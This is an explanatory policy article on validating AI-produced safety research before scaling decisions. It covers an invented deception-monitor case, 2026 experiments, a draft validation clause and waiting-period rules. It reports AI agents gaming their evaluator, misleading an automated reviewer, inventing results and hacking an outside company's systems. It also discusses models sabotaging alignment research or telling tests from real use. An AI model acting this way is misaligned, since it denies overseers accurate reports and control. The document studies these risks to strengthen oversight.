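# Commitments by AI developers to wait for validation before relying on AI-produced safety research

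## What it means to rely on safety research done by AI

AI developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI use their own AI systems to do a growing part of their research, including research on whether AI systems are safe. The systems write code, run experiments and draft reports of the results. A company that wants to train or release a stronger model needs reasons to think the risks are acceptable, and those reasons can now come from safety research done by an AI system. People can check this research, but checking takes time and skill, and the systems can produce results faster than people can check them.

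One possible response is a commitment to wait, in which the developer promises, or a law requires, that nobody uses an AI-produced result to justify a stronger model until someone independent has checked it. Such a commitment needs rules for what starts and ends the wait. Outsiders also need some way to learn which results a decision depended on, and the developer needs some reason to keep its word when a competitor does not. Company policies and a few laws already contain pieces of this, but the whole arrangement is best treated as a proposal.

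### An invented case

The following case and its numbers are fictional. A developer has a model, A, and wants to train a much larger one, B. Its staff ask A to find a better way of catching deception. A reads the literature and writes a monitor, a program that reads another model's reasoning and actions and flags the suspicious ones. A then writes 200 test transcripts in which a model deceives its user, and runs the monitor on them. The monitor flags 190. A reports that the method catches 95% of deceptive behaviour. The company's safety team reads the report, finds nothing wrong with it and cites it in the document arguing for training B. Two weeks later the leadership approves the run.

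A's project is *automated safety research*, meaning research on the safety of AI systems in which an AI system does most of the work, such as designing and running experiments or writing up results. The 95% figure becomes a *safety claim* once someone uses it to argue that B, or the run that produces B, is acceptably safe. The document that cites the figure is a *safety case*, a structured written argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The approval is a *scaling decision*, meaning any decision to train a more capable model, use it internally or release it.

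*Reliance* means using a safety claim as a reason for a decision that might have gone otherwise without it. If the leadership would have approved B anyway, say because other evidence showed that B would be too weak to do serious harm, then they cited the claim without relying on it. But suppose they argued that B may be able to do serious harm and may deceive people, but that the monitor will catch it. That argument depends on the monitor, so the 95% figure is an *essential claim*, a safety claim without which the safety argument for a decision fails. A safety case might cite dozens of results and have only two or three essential claims. Any rule about checking would take far less work to follow if it applied only to those.

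*Validation* is a check of a safety claim by people or methods independent of the system that produced it, such as replication or a test of the claim's predictions. Nobody in the story has done this. The safety team checked only the write-up, and a second copy of A agreeing with the first would add little. Suppose an outside team now writes 200 new deceptive transcripts, some by hand and some with another company's model, and the monitor flags only 118. A's own transcripts shared a habit of phrasing, and the monitor had been detecting that phrasing. Nobody cheated, and A's count of 190 was accurate, but it was a mistake to generalize from those transcripts to all deception.

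The remaining terms concern promises. A *safety framework* is a developer's published policy on which risks it measures and what it will do at each level. It may include *if-then commitments*, promises that if a stated condition is met, the developer will have stated safeguards in place or stop work until it does. A *validation condition* would be a clause that bars a scaling decision from relying on an AI-produced safety claim until someone has validated the claim. In the story, the company would have had to hold B back until the outside team reported, and the safety team would have gone back to work after the 59% result. A *waiting period* is a cruder measure, a fixed time during which nobody may use a newly trained model for stated purposes. It ends on a set date even if nobody has checked anything. An *embedded evaluator* is an outside assessor with continuing access inside a developer,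 similar to an employee's. Such an assessor might have noticed who wrote the test transcripts. *Defection* would have occurred if the company had agreed to a validation condition but approved B early, openly or in secret, while its competitors kept to theirs.

### Errors without sabotage

The invented failure follows a pattern described in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the AI Security Institute, a British government body. The paper is about alignment research, the part of safety research that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. It argues that automating this research could produce a convincing safety assessment that is badly wrong, even if no AI system sabotages the work.

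The argument rests on tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Errors in these tasks can make a safety case fail even when every result in it is correct. One task is deciding what a measurable proxy, such as an honesty test score, implies about how a powerful model will behave once people use it. Another is judging how strong the combined evidence from several experiments is. Ten experiments that share a hidden assumption provide much weaker evidence than ten independent ones, and experiments designed by one model are likely to share assumptions.

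Bowkis and colleagues accept that human researchers make these mistakes too, but they expect AI mistakes to be harder to find. Training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves those that they miss. Some errors will also be unlike human ones. Their example is an agent that names a test file "scheming_test.py", which gives the model under test a hint about what the test is for. In most sciences later work would expose such errors, but here the later evidence might be the behaviour of a misaligned model already in use. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this could happen and give examples, but they do not measure how often it does.

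### Two experiments from 2026

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) report the more encouraging experiment in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. Two of the three have ties to Anthropic, whose models did the research. They chose ten known faults of language models, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into helping with something harmful). For each fault, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would propose a training method, describe it in a short paper before seeing any result, train a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and receive a score from a separate evaluator.

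The scoring made shortcuts difficult. On each of three to five benchmarks, the evaluator computed what fraction of the possible improvement the method had achieved:

(score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

It then took the geometric mean of these fractions, so a method scored zero overall if it failed to improve just one of the benchmarks. The agents never saw the test questions, and the evaluator disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

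For all ten faults, the agents' top method beat the untrained model on a further benchmark unknown to the agents. The gains also carried over to models between 1.8 and 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight human researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety contributed 30 ideas on seven of the faults, spending up to eight hours on each. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Chen and colleagues rightly decline to call this a direct comparison. The humans submitted one idea and could not revise it, while the AI figure is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so luck alone pushes it upward.

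This is little evidence about whether unchecked output can be trusted, because the output was checked at every step against measures that people had chosen in advance. When Chen and colleagues let agents optimise a single benchmark, the improvement did not generalise. They also found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to score higher by chance, in ten it built training data to imitate the benchmark, and in eight it tried to mislead the automated reviewer (some attempts involved more than one of these). None of the 39 became a reported result. But the model that confirmed the cheating was also Claude Opus 4.8, so the 2.4% excludes any cheating that model would overlook in its own work.

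A smaller trial in the same study is closer to the situation of A and B. Claude Sonnet 5 built training data to improve an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten faults, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training. But in this trial, Sonnet 5 had been optimising for the same audit that produced the score.

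In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested an AI agent on research that had no ready-made score. They took the central questions from two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question concerned the "personas" that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when the data a model receives has drifted from its training data. The agent, running Claude Opus 4.8, had six days on each question, $3,000 of model use, extra computing power and access to the open web. The human researchers then graded the agent's papers as conference reviewers would, and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

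The agents did all the engineering. They also proposed sensible hypotheses, similar to the researchers' own early ones, but tested them on small or hand-picked data and dropped them within hours. In the drift-detection project, the agent tried several signals, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal existed. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this "a huge leap". The error matters for safety cases, where an essential claim may well take the form "we looked for the dangerous behaviour and did not find it".

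The findings on honesty were better. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents hid or misrepresented experiments in the finished papers. Subordinate agents invented or distorted a result five times, and the main agent, which had instructions to double-check, caught it each time. AI reviewers raised many of the same objections as the human experts did later, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Since both papers were poor, the experiment cannot show whether the AI reviewers would have recognised a good one.

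Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI system had written them. Some of the lead researchers disclose that they were already known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is near. A rerun of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reproduced most of the failures, which makes it less likely that they were a quirk of one model. Conferences also reject papers for being unoriginal, but an unoriginal result can still be true. The reviewers' complaint that matters for reliance is that the conclusions did not follow from the evidence.

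The safety claim in the invented case has two parts, and each experiment bears on one of them. The first part is that a monitor flags 190 of 200 transcripts. Chen and colleagues found that AI work held up on this sort of question when the tests were good. The second part is that this count means B cannot deceive people unnoticed. Deciding that requires judging evidence, and the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment did this badly.

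The experiments also indicate how much money and time checking can take. In the first experiment, an agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the human researchers received $150. Kirgis and colleagues could study only two papers because each review took an expert days. A reviewer who spent one working day on each of the 1,601 methods that Chen and colleagues' agents produced would need more than six years.

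### How much of the research AI now does

The available figures come mostly from the developers themselves. In June 2026 Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* put the share of the company's newly merged code that Claude had written at more than 80% as of May, up from the low single digits before February 2025. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with the model Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic itself thinks the true gain was somewhat lower. By the autumn, staff who used its strongest internal model put their productivity at about 12 times what it would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

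That last figure comes from informal polls and interviews that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gathered during an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. METR's own estimate is lower. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that METR found the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times faster since October 2025 than before, and attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training on its own. Anthropic redacted much of the report before publication. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder for others to check.

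OpenAI made similar claims in July 2026, when it advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later training of a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues point out that OpenAI did not mention this contribution in its 81-page system card, the document in which a developer describes a model's abilities and risks.

None of these numbers measures the share of safety research done by AI. Lines of code measure quantity, and people are poor judges of their own productivity. Anthropic describes the closest thing to a direct example, a project in which Claude agents studied whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best achievable. The agents closed 97%, over 800 cumulative hours and with about $18,000 of computing.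 People chose the problem and the scoring, and the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells. A safety case that cited the 97% without that limitation would overstate what the method could do.

The same post predicts that human review will become the bottleneck if people cannot read code as fast as Claude writes it. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that this has already happened inside Anthropic.

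### What current commitments depend on

Most existing promises grew out of a different worry, about what a model might enable someone to do. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (2025) summarizes the core idea of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and similar frameworks: the developer tests a model for dangerous capabilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and holds back a risky one until adequate safeguards are in place. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025. Most such initiatives are voluntary, but California and New York have binding rules. According to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, these rules require developers to test their models and to publish the results, a safety framework and system cards.

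Some newer commitments depend on something other than capability. Anthropic's policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes a comment by METR's Ajeya Cotra, who believes the company has already crossed it. In November 2026 Anthropic also announced that it would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones, as The Straits Times reports in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* mentions that Anthropic assesses the safety of significant algorithmic advances before it builds them into training. This practice is the closest of the three to validating AI-produced safety research, but it covers research that changes the model rather than evidence that the model is safe.

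The main triggers are a model's capabilities, its newness and the speed of progress. The origin of the safety evidence is not among them, although some company's policy may include a narrower clause about AI-produced evidence. This omission may matter more as capability tests become less reliable. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and developers who cannot trust those tests will presumably rely more on other evidence, including monitoring. The developer in the invented case could test B for dangerous capabilities, publish its framework and its system card, keep B out of AI research for 14 days, and still have approved the training run because of 200 transcripts that A wrote for its own test.

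## If-then commitments and how one could require validation

A promise that closed this gap could take the familiar form of an if-then commitment, which has five parts: a trigger, a required safeguard, an action if the safeguard is missing, a condition for resuming work, and someone who decides. A validation condition can use the same parts with a different trigger.

### A model that could guide a novice to a weapon

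Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR on early versions of if-then commitments in 2023, explained the idea in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. In his main example, the trigger, or "tripwire", is a model's ability to coach a malicious novice well enough that the novice has a substantial chance of producing and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. Karnofsky's notes suggest this could mean that someone with a college education, $50,000, six months and no deep expertise would succeed more than 10% of the time with the model's help.

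The developer may release a model with this ability only in ways that reliably stop a determined user from getting such advice. It must also protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, well enough that terrorists would be very unlikely to get them. If it cannot do both, it should not release or even store the model until it can. Karnofsky adds that this probably means pausing development earlier, when there are signs that the tripwire is close.

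The example is least specific about who decides. Karnofsky mentions boards of directors, outside auditors and eventually regulators, but when he wrote, companies mostly judged themselves. Some of their frameworks were more detailed than others. All three policies in an early edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* had conditions for halting development. OpenAI's ruled out further development of any model that still scored above "high" risk after safeguards. Google DeepMind's listed possible safeguards but left the company to choose among them case by case. Companies have since revised these documents.

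### Pausing together

Karnofsky's example binds one developer at a time. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing* (2023), proposed a scheme for all the leading developers at once, with five steps:

1. Developers, or outside organisations, test the most capable models for dangerous capabilities.
2. Whenever a model fails a set of tests, its developer pauses.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause related work too.
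4. During the pause, the developer contains the model, finds out why it failed and tries to make it safer.
5. Developers resume only when they reach certain safety thresholds.

During the pause, the developer stops training and releasing the failed model and any similar ones, restricts access to similar models already in use, and stops publishing related research. Alaga and Schuett are less sure that the developer should also stop doing that research.

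The scheme has four versions, which differ in what makes developers pause. The weakest relies on public pressure. In another, developers agree among themselves to pause under certain conditions. In a third, a single auditor tests several developers' models, and those developers all agree to pause if any model fails. In the strictest version, the law requires both the tests and the pause. Having an auditor tell developers about a failure might also ease problems with competition law.

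Notifying other developers would be useful for safety research too. Suppose the company in the invented case had published its monitor and three competitors had started using it. The outside team's finding that the monitor caught only 59% of deceptive transcripts would undermine the competitors' safety cases as well, so they would need to know about it.

### A clause about evidence

In both schemes, work continues unless a test turns up something bad. A validation condition reverses this default. It is triggered when a decision depends on an unchecked claim, and the decision has to wait until the claim passes a check, so the developer does not proceed if nobody does the check.

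OpenAI already has a small rule with this default. In August 2026 it tightened its monitoring after its agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), staff who receive an alert about a likely breach of a critical security boundary have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. That month OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it tested its safeguards and gathered "more evidence of alignment". (In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever scores well.) OpenAI has therefore made a large run wait for evidence, but neither measure depended on whether people or AI systems produced that evidence.

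A clause that did might read as follows. The wording is a draft for illustration and does not come from any company's policy.

> 1. We will not make a scaling decision if its safety case contains an AI-produced essential claim that an independent validator has not validated.
> 2. A claim is AI-produced if an AI system did most of the work of designing the test, making the test material, analysing the results or interpreting them.
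> 3. Every safety case will list its essential claims and state who or what produced each one.
> 4. To validate a claim, the validator must state in advance which results would count against it, test it on material that the system behind the claim did not produce, and report in writing that it passed. A claim that the validator could not assess has not passed.
> 5. If a claim has not passed, we will delay the decision until it passes, or until we have a safety case that does not need it.
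> 6. Only the board's safety committee may waive this condition. It must publish its reasons, and each waiver covers one decision.

After the outside team's test, the invented developer could have met this clause by rewriting its safety case around the 59% figure. The clause makes the figure more trustworthy but sets no minimum for it, so the developer's leaders would still have had to decide whether a monitor that misses four in ten deceptive transcripts is good enough.

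### What the wording has to settle

People and models now work together on most research, so "AI-produced" is hard to define. Nearly every experiment at Anthropic would qualify if judged by lines of code, but almost none would if judged by who chose the question. The draft treats four kinds of work separately, so it covers A's transcripts even though people set the project. People could still disagree about whether some work qualifies, for example when a researcher has rewritten half of the transcripts.

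A rule requiring validation of every essential claim, whoever produced it, would probably be better. Human researchers make mistakes too, and a developer could no longer escape the rule by putting a person's name on A's work. The record of who did what would still matter, because it would show who is independent enough to do the checking. The disadvantage is that people would spend scarce time checking other people's work, although this should take less time as AI systems do more of the research.

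One can test whether a claim is essential by deleting it and checking whether the argument still holds. This test fails when a safety case has backups. Suppose the developer argues that one monitor will catch deception, and that a second monitor will catch it if the first does not. Deleting either claim leaves the other, so neither looks essential. But if the same AI model tested both monitors on the same transcripts, one mistake could undermine both claims. A better test would simultaneously delete all the claims that share a model, dataset or method.

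The developer also has to decide how much checking is enough. Reading the report, as the invented safety team did, takes the least work. Rerunning A's code on A's transcripts would have produced 190 out of 200 again, so it would have caught a false count but not the real problem, which new transcripts exposed. If the claim is that something does not exist, more tests of the same kind may miss it again, so the validator could instead give a skilled team a fixed time to find a counterexample. Karnofsky describes this approach for safeguards against misuse, where a "red team" certifies a safeguard only after trying and failing to break it.

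Checking of this kind takes a lot of work. In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to let Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, assess four claims. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, one is that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers, and another is that the models' reasoning would reveal any subversion. Apollo is sending six people for four months. If they work only on those four claims, each claim will take six person-months, and a safety case with 12 claims of similar difficulty would occupy the same team for a year. A developer will not accept a year's delay for every model, so it would need more validators, fewer essential claims or easier ones. A fixed waiting period would be more predictable than waiting for validation to finish.

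Some power to waive the rule seems necessary, because a new model might, for example, fix a serious security flaw in the current one. But the executives who want the new model should not be able to grant the waiver alone. At OpenAI, an internal safety group advises and the company's leadership makes the final decision, according to its *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. The draft instead gives the power to grant waivers to a board committee and requires it to publish its reasons, so outsiders can at least count the exceptions.

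### OpenAI's statement on safety cases

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) treats safety cases as arguments for deploying a system. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers also use them to justify developing a system. OpenAI took up this broader use on 28 September 2026 in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which stated that "structured safety documentation should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run."

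OpenAI's guidelines require documentation, which the company wrote would "ideally" rise to the level of a safety case, an "aspirational north star". It doubts that safety cases for AI can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected behaviour. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that the guidelines cover only RL training, not the use of models inside or outside the company.

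*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report on the guidelines by Bu Shuqing, gives the most detailed account of the approval process. Someone outside the training team looks for flaws in the safety case and estimates the risk separately, then presents both in a dissenting report. The training team has to respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. Auditors get enough access to verify the argument. If someone later finds a problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a new security vulnerability, OpenAI is to start a prepared plan for pausing every affected run.

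These rules contain most of the parts of a validation condition: a written argument, a person whose job is to attack it, access for auditors, a veto and a plan for stopping. But none of the published summaries lists a rule that treats AI-produced evidence differently or requires independent validation of particular claims before a run. The closest thing is in IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, another Chinese report, which says OpenAI wants to be able to identify everything that a misaligned model contributed to, such as training data it generated or work it graded, so that staff can remove the effects. That would not have helped the invented developer, because the problem was that Model A's transcripts were a bad test, not that Model A was misaligned.

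The dissenting report's writer might have caught the mistake by asking where the transcripts came from. The guidelines also encourage using AI agents alongside people to find flaws in training data, so some of the evidence in these safety cases will probably be AI-produced.

The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, calls the guidelines a good aspirational list and a large improvement on current practice, but doubts that following all of them would amount to a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He would also give both the board and technical staff a veto, so that the power to stop a run is not limited to one level of management. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the processes the company had introduced, and described a safety review that a model must pass before each new stage of development. The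 company's safety advisory group "may" review the resulting decisions, but is not required to.

### Twelve claims

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much validation could achieve. Suppose a safety case has 12 essential claims, all AI-produced, and each has a 5% chance of being false. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 12 are true is

0.95¹² ≈ 0.54

So the argument has almost an even chance of containing at least one false essential claim, although each claim looks quite reliable by itself.

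Now suppose that validators catch 80% of false claims and never reject a true one, and that the developer replaces each rejected claim with another that passes. Of 100 claims, 95 are true and pass, four are false and fail, and one is false and passes. The chance that a claim is false once it has passed is therefore 1 in 96, or about 1%. The chance that all 12 are true becomes

(95/96)¹² ≈ 0.88

This takes an average of 12.5 checks per safety case, so replacing the rejected claims adds little work. Even if validators also wrongly rejected a tenth of the true claims, the result would be about 0.87 and the number of checks would rise to about 14, so overcautious validators would mostly add time.

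The inputs are guesses, and the result is sensitive to them. For other input values, the table gives the chance that all 12 claims are true, still assuming that errors are independent and that validators reject no true claims.

| Chance that a claim is false | No validation | Validators catch 40% | Validators catch 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| 5% | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| 10% | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.77 |

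Shortening the argument helps nearly as much as good validation. If only three claims are essential and each has a 5% chance of being false, the chance that all are true is 0.86 without any checking. This favors simple safety cases, though a developer could also get down to three claims by packing several assertions into each.

A model's errors are unlikely to be independent of each other. The same training shapes every test the model designs, so a bad habit can affect all of them. The model may also reuse code or data from one experiment in the next, or build a new claim on an earlier one. Bowkis and colleagues argue that training on human approval could increase the correlation, because it leaves in place the mistakes that reviewers tend to miss. These reasons don't establish how strong the correlation is.

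Correlation between errors raises the chance that all 12 claims are true. In the extreme case, all 12 depend on one set of transcripts. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the transcripts are misleading, in which case every claim is false, and that otherwise every claim is true. The chance that all 12 are true is then 0.95, compared with 0.54 if the errors were independent, because the errors fall together in a few bad safety cases instead of being spread over many.

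But backups are much less useful when errors in the evidence for them are correlated. Suppose a developer has three safeguards, any one of which would prevent a disaster, and A has produced evidence that each of them works. If each of these three claims has a 5% chance of being false, all three are false in 1 of 8,000 cases when the errors are independent, but in 1 of 20 when they always occur together.

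It can also defeat the validation. A validator with an 80% chance of noticing misleading transcripts would raise the figure from 0.95 to 0.99. In the extreme case, a validator model with the same blind spot would notice nothing, and the figure would stay at 0.95. The developer would have 12 successful checks on file and believe the risk of a false claim was 1%, when it was 5%. The draft clause therefore requires test material from another source.

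None of these figures is the probability that model B is safe. B might be harmless even if a claim about it is false, and, as Bowkis and colleagues warned, true claims can still form a bad argument. One could address the second problem by listing the final inference as a separate essential claim and having someone validate it, although it is the hardest kind of claim to check.

### Whether capability thresholds are enough

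A supporter of the existing frameworks might object that capability thresholds already cover the danger. If B cannot do serious harm, mistakes in the safety research hardly matter. If it can, the developer must have safeguards in place, no matter who did the research.

A threshold determines when a developer needs a safeguard, but the developer still needs evidence that the safeguard works. In Karnofsky's example, a determined user must "reliably fail" to get help with a weapon. That is a safety claim, and an AI system may have produced the evidence for it. If the evidence is wrong, the developer can follow the commitment exactly and still release a dangerous model.

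The test of whether a model has reached the threshold can be wrong in the same way. OpenAI describes a growing suite of automated evaluations, which it needs to keep up with more frequent model improvements, and expert-led "deep dives" to ensure that the evaluations measure the right things. If an AI system designed a faulty test that made B appear to fall below the threshold, the required safeguards would not take effect. A validation condition therefore works best when added to capability thresholds, since it covers the evidence for both the "if" and the "then".

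The objection is right about weak models. If good tests show that B falls far short of every threshold, the safety case may have just one essential claim, that B is too weak to do serious harm. Under the draft clause, the developer would need to validate at most that claim and could cite any amount of unchecked AI research alongside it.

### Whether anyone can define "validated"

A more serious objection is that "validated" is too vague to serve as the condition in an if-then commitment. Researchers disagree about what counts as a replication, and a developer under pressure would choose the standard that is easiest to meet.

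Capability thresholds have the same problem, and developers use them anyway. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, criticised Anthropic's original framework for open-ended definitions of its safety levels and for numerical thresholds without a rigorous justification. Alaga and Schuett call the definition of a failed test one of the most important and most difficult parts of their scheme, and leave it open. Karnofsky admits that nobody could run the ideal test of his tripwire, in which novices would try to make a weapon. Developers use easier substitutes, such as exam questions in biology. Poor performance on a task much easier than making a weapon is some evidence that a model could not guide a novice through making one.

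Validation could develop in the same way, from an ideal that nobody can meet to a set of easier checks. Kasirzadeh's article uses a distinction from the social sciences that would help to choose them. A measure is *reliable* if it gives consistent results, and *valid* if it reflects what it is supposed to measure. A's test of its monitor was reliable, since anyone who reran it would have got 190 again, but it was not valid, because it measured sensitivity to A's phrasing. Accepting reruns as validation would establish only reliability, so the minimum should be a test on new material with a pass mark that the validator sets beforehand. For a claim like "the monitor flags 95% of deceptive transcripts", an outsider could then tell whether the developer had complied.

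The outcome of validation is much less definite for a claim like "training did not incentivize subversion", which is one of the four that Apollo is to assess. No single experiment can settle it, and two competent validators could reach different verdicts. Apollo plans to publish its methods and limitations, including any questions that it could not assess. The draft clause counts such questions as not passed, so uncertainty would delay the decision. OpenAI's 30-minute rule similarly requires staff to stop whenever they cannot show that an alert is false, so they can follow it without an exact definition of a security breach.

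This approach will delay some safe models for a long time and tempt the developer to appoint validators who rarely express doubt. Both problems are worst for judgements about what the evidence as a whole implies. The draft clause could therefore work fairly well for measurements now. For broader judgements, it could require a developer to get a second opinion and publish the reasons for any waiver, but it could not guarantee that the second opinion was right.

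## Waiting periods before a new model may do AI research

A fixed waiting period avoids arguments about what "validated" means, because anyone who knows the dates can tell whether the developer complied. Anthropic announced such a rule on 30 November 2026. For 14 days after training a new frontier model (one of the most capable of its time), the company will not use it for research that would make later models more capable. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, presented the rule in an essay that also called for a law requiring a much longer wait.

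*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) rejects stopping or pausing AI development but argues that developers now need to slow down. Amodei's concern is recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build more capable successors, which then do the same. He compares a waiting period to a nuclear reactor's control rod, which keeps a chain reaction from running away. According to The Straits Times, he thinks even a short delay is enough to stop a new model from going straight to work on the next generation. The wait would also give researchers time to study the model before it helps build anything, and this second purpose brings the rule close to validation.

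### What the two waits cover

The proposed law differs from Anthropic's own rule in the length of the waiting period and in other ways. The terms below come from Mathur and Diario TI, a Spanish-language technology news site.

| | Anthropic's rule | Amodei's proposed law |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Anthropic | Frontier companies only |
| Models | Each model that advances the frontier | Models that are significantly more capable |
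| Start of the wait | End of training | End of training |
| Length | 14 days | 60 to 90 days |
| Barred use | Research to make future models more capable | Research to advance the next frontier models |
| Exempt use | Security, alignment and safety work, once Anthropic clears the model for internal use | Safety work |
| Who can lengthen it | Anthropic | A qualified agency |

Diario TI reports that Amodei describes Anthropic's measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments, so the company could shorten the 14 days or drop the rule. The legal version is only an outline in an essay. A draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated earlier in the autumn did not include Amodei's ideas on pacing. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Zvi quotes Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, as saying the ideas were so new that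 the company was still working out whether and how to turn them into policy language.

The 14-day wait may restrict Anthropic less than it seems to. It starts when training ends, but staff cannot use the model for ordinary work until the company clears it for internal use. If clearance takes ten days, the rule delays capability research by only four more days, and if clearance takes three weeks, the rule adds no delay. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic has already delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model, so clearance can take a long time. A wait of 60 to 90 days would be much more likely to outlast clearance.

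Another weakness of the legal version is that someone has to decide when a model is "significantly" more capable. Developers now release models in quick succession. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Amodei's plan, counts four Gemini 4 models from Google between mid-October and 18 November. If each model in such a series were slightly better than the last, perhaps none would trigger the wait, although the fourth might be far more capable than what Google was using in September. A law could prevent this by comparing each new model with the best one that had already completed its wait.

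The wording would also have to cover unfinished models, because a model may be useful for research before the last stage of training is over. If the waiting period and the ban both start when training ends, a developer could use an early version before then. Banning capability research with any version of the model until the waiting period is over would prevent this.

### The exemption for safety work

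Under both versions, the newest model may do safety research before the waiting period ends. At Anthropic, this work can start as soon as the company approves the model for internal use, as Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* confirms.

Suppose the hypothetical developer of models A and B had adopted Anthropic's rule. A finishes training on 1 March. On 5 March, the company clears it for internal use, and it can start work on the deception monitor that day. A reports the 95% figure on 8 March, a week before it may do any research to make B more capable. On 9 March, the leadership cites the figure and approves B's training run. The developer has followed the rule, because the rule slows capability research but doesn't limit how the developer may use a safety claim.

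The wait also would not help if A did the same work in May. It depends on the model's age, so it would have ended on 15 March, before there was anything to check.

There are still good reasons for the exemption. Researchers have to use a new model in order to test it. If stronger models are better at finding flaws in monitors and in other models, a ban would also leave safety researchers with worse tools. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals published in August 2026 by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argues that a slowdown is most valuable late in the process, partly because smarter AI systems can then help with alignment. The exemption also means that only safety teams may use the best model for research between its clearance and the end of the 14 days, which may draw some effort towards safety.

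The first objection is that safety research and capability research are hard to tell apart. AI Futures Project expects most research to be a mixture of both, and expects a regulator to know much less about any project than the company does. If Chen and colleagues had given their agents programming tests instead of tests for deception and sycophancy, for example, the agents would have been doing capability research with the same tools. A company that wanted to start early could choose or describe its projects so that they counted as the permitted kind.

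Some alignment research also shapes the next model directly, as when Claude Sonnet 5 built training data for a more capable model in Chen and colleagues' smaller trial. Anthropic's rule would presumably allow a new model to do this during the 14 days, since the purpose is alignment. One advantage that AI Futures Project lists for keeping new models out of AI research is that it delays when AI systems could sabotage the research or align the next model to themselves. A new model with bad aims could do a lot of harm in alignment research, and the exemption lets it do that work when people know least about it.

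Developers also use safety results to decide whether to scale further. If the new model can produce a persuasive safety case for its successor in a week, and human researchers would have needed two months, the exempt work may bring the next training run forward by more than the rule delays it. That would be good if the safety case were sound, but the rule doesn't require anyone to check whether it is.

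Unlike removing the exemption, a validation condition would deal with this without taking the best tools away from safety researchers. The new model could start safety research on the day it was cleared, and the developer could use the results to improve its monitors or to decide what to investigate next. Only scaling decisions that depended on the results would have to wait until the results had been checked.

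### Older models, published research and a cap on risk

AI Futures Project proposed four options for American regulators, some of which avoid the exemption. The simplest is a temporary stop, during which companies would have to spend all their computing power on *external inference* (running existing models for customers). The group regards this as a stopgap until one of the more flexible options is ready.

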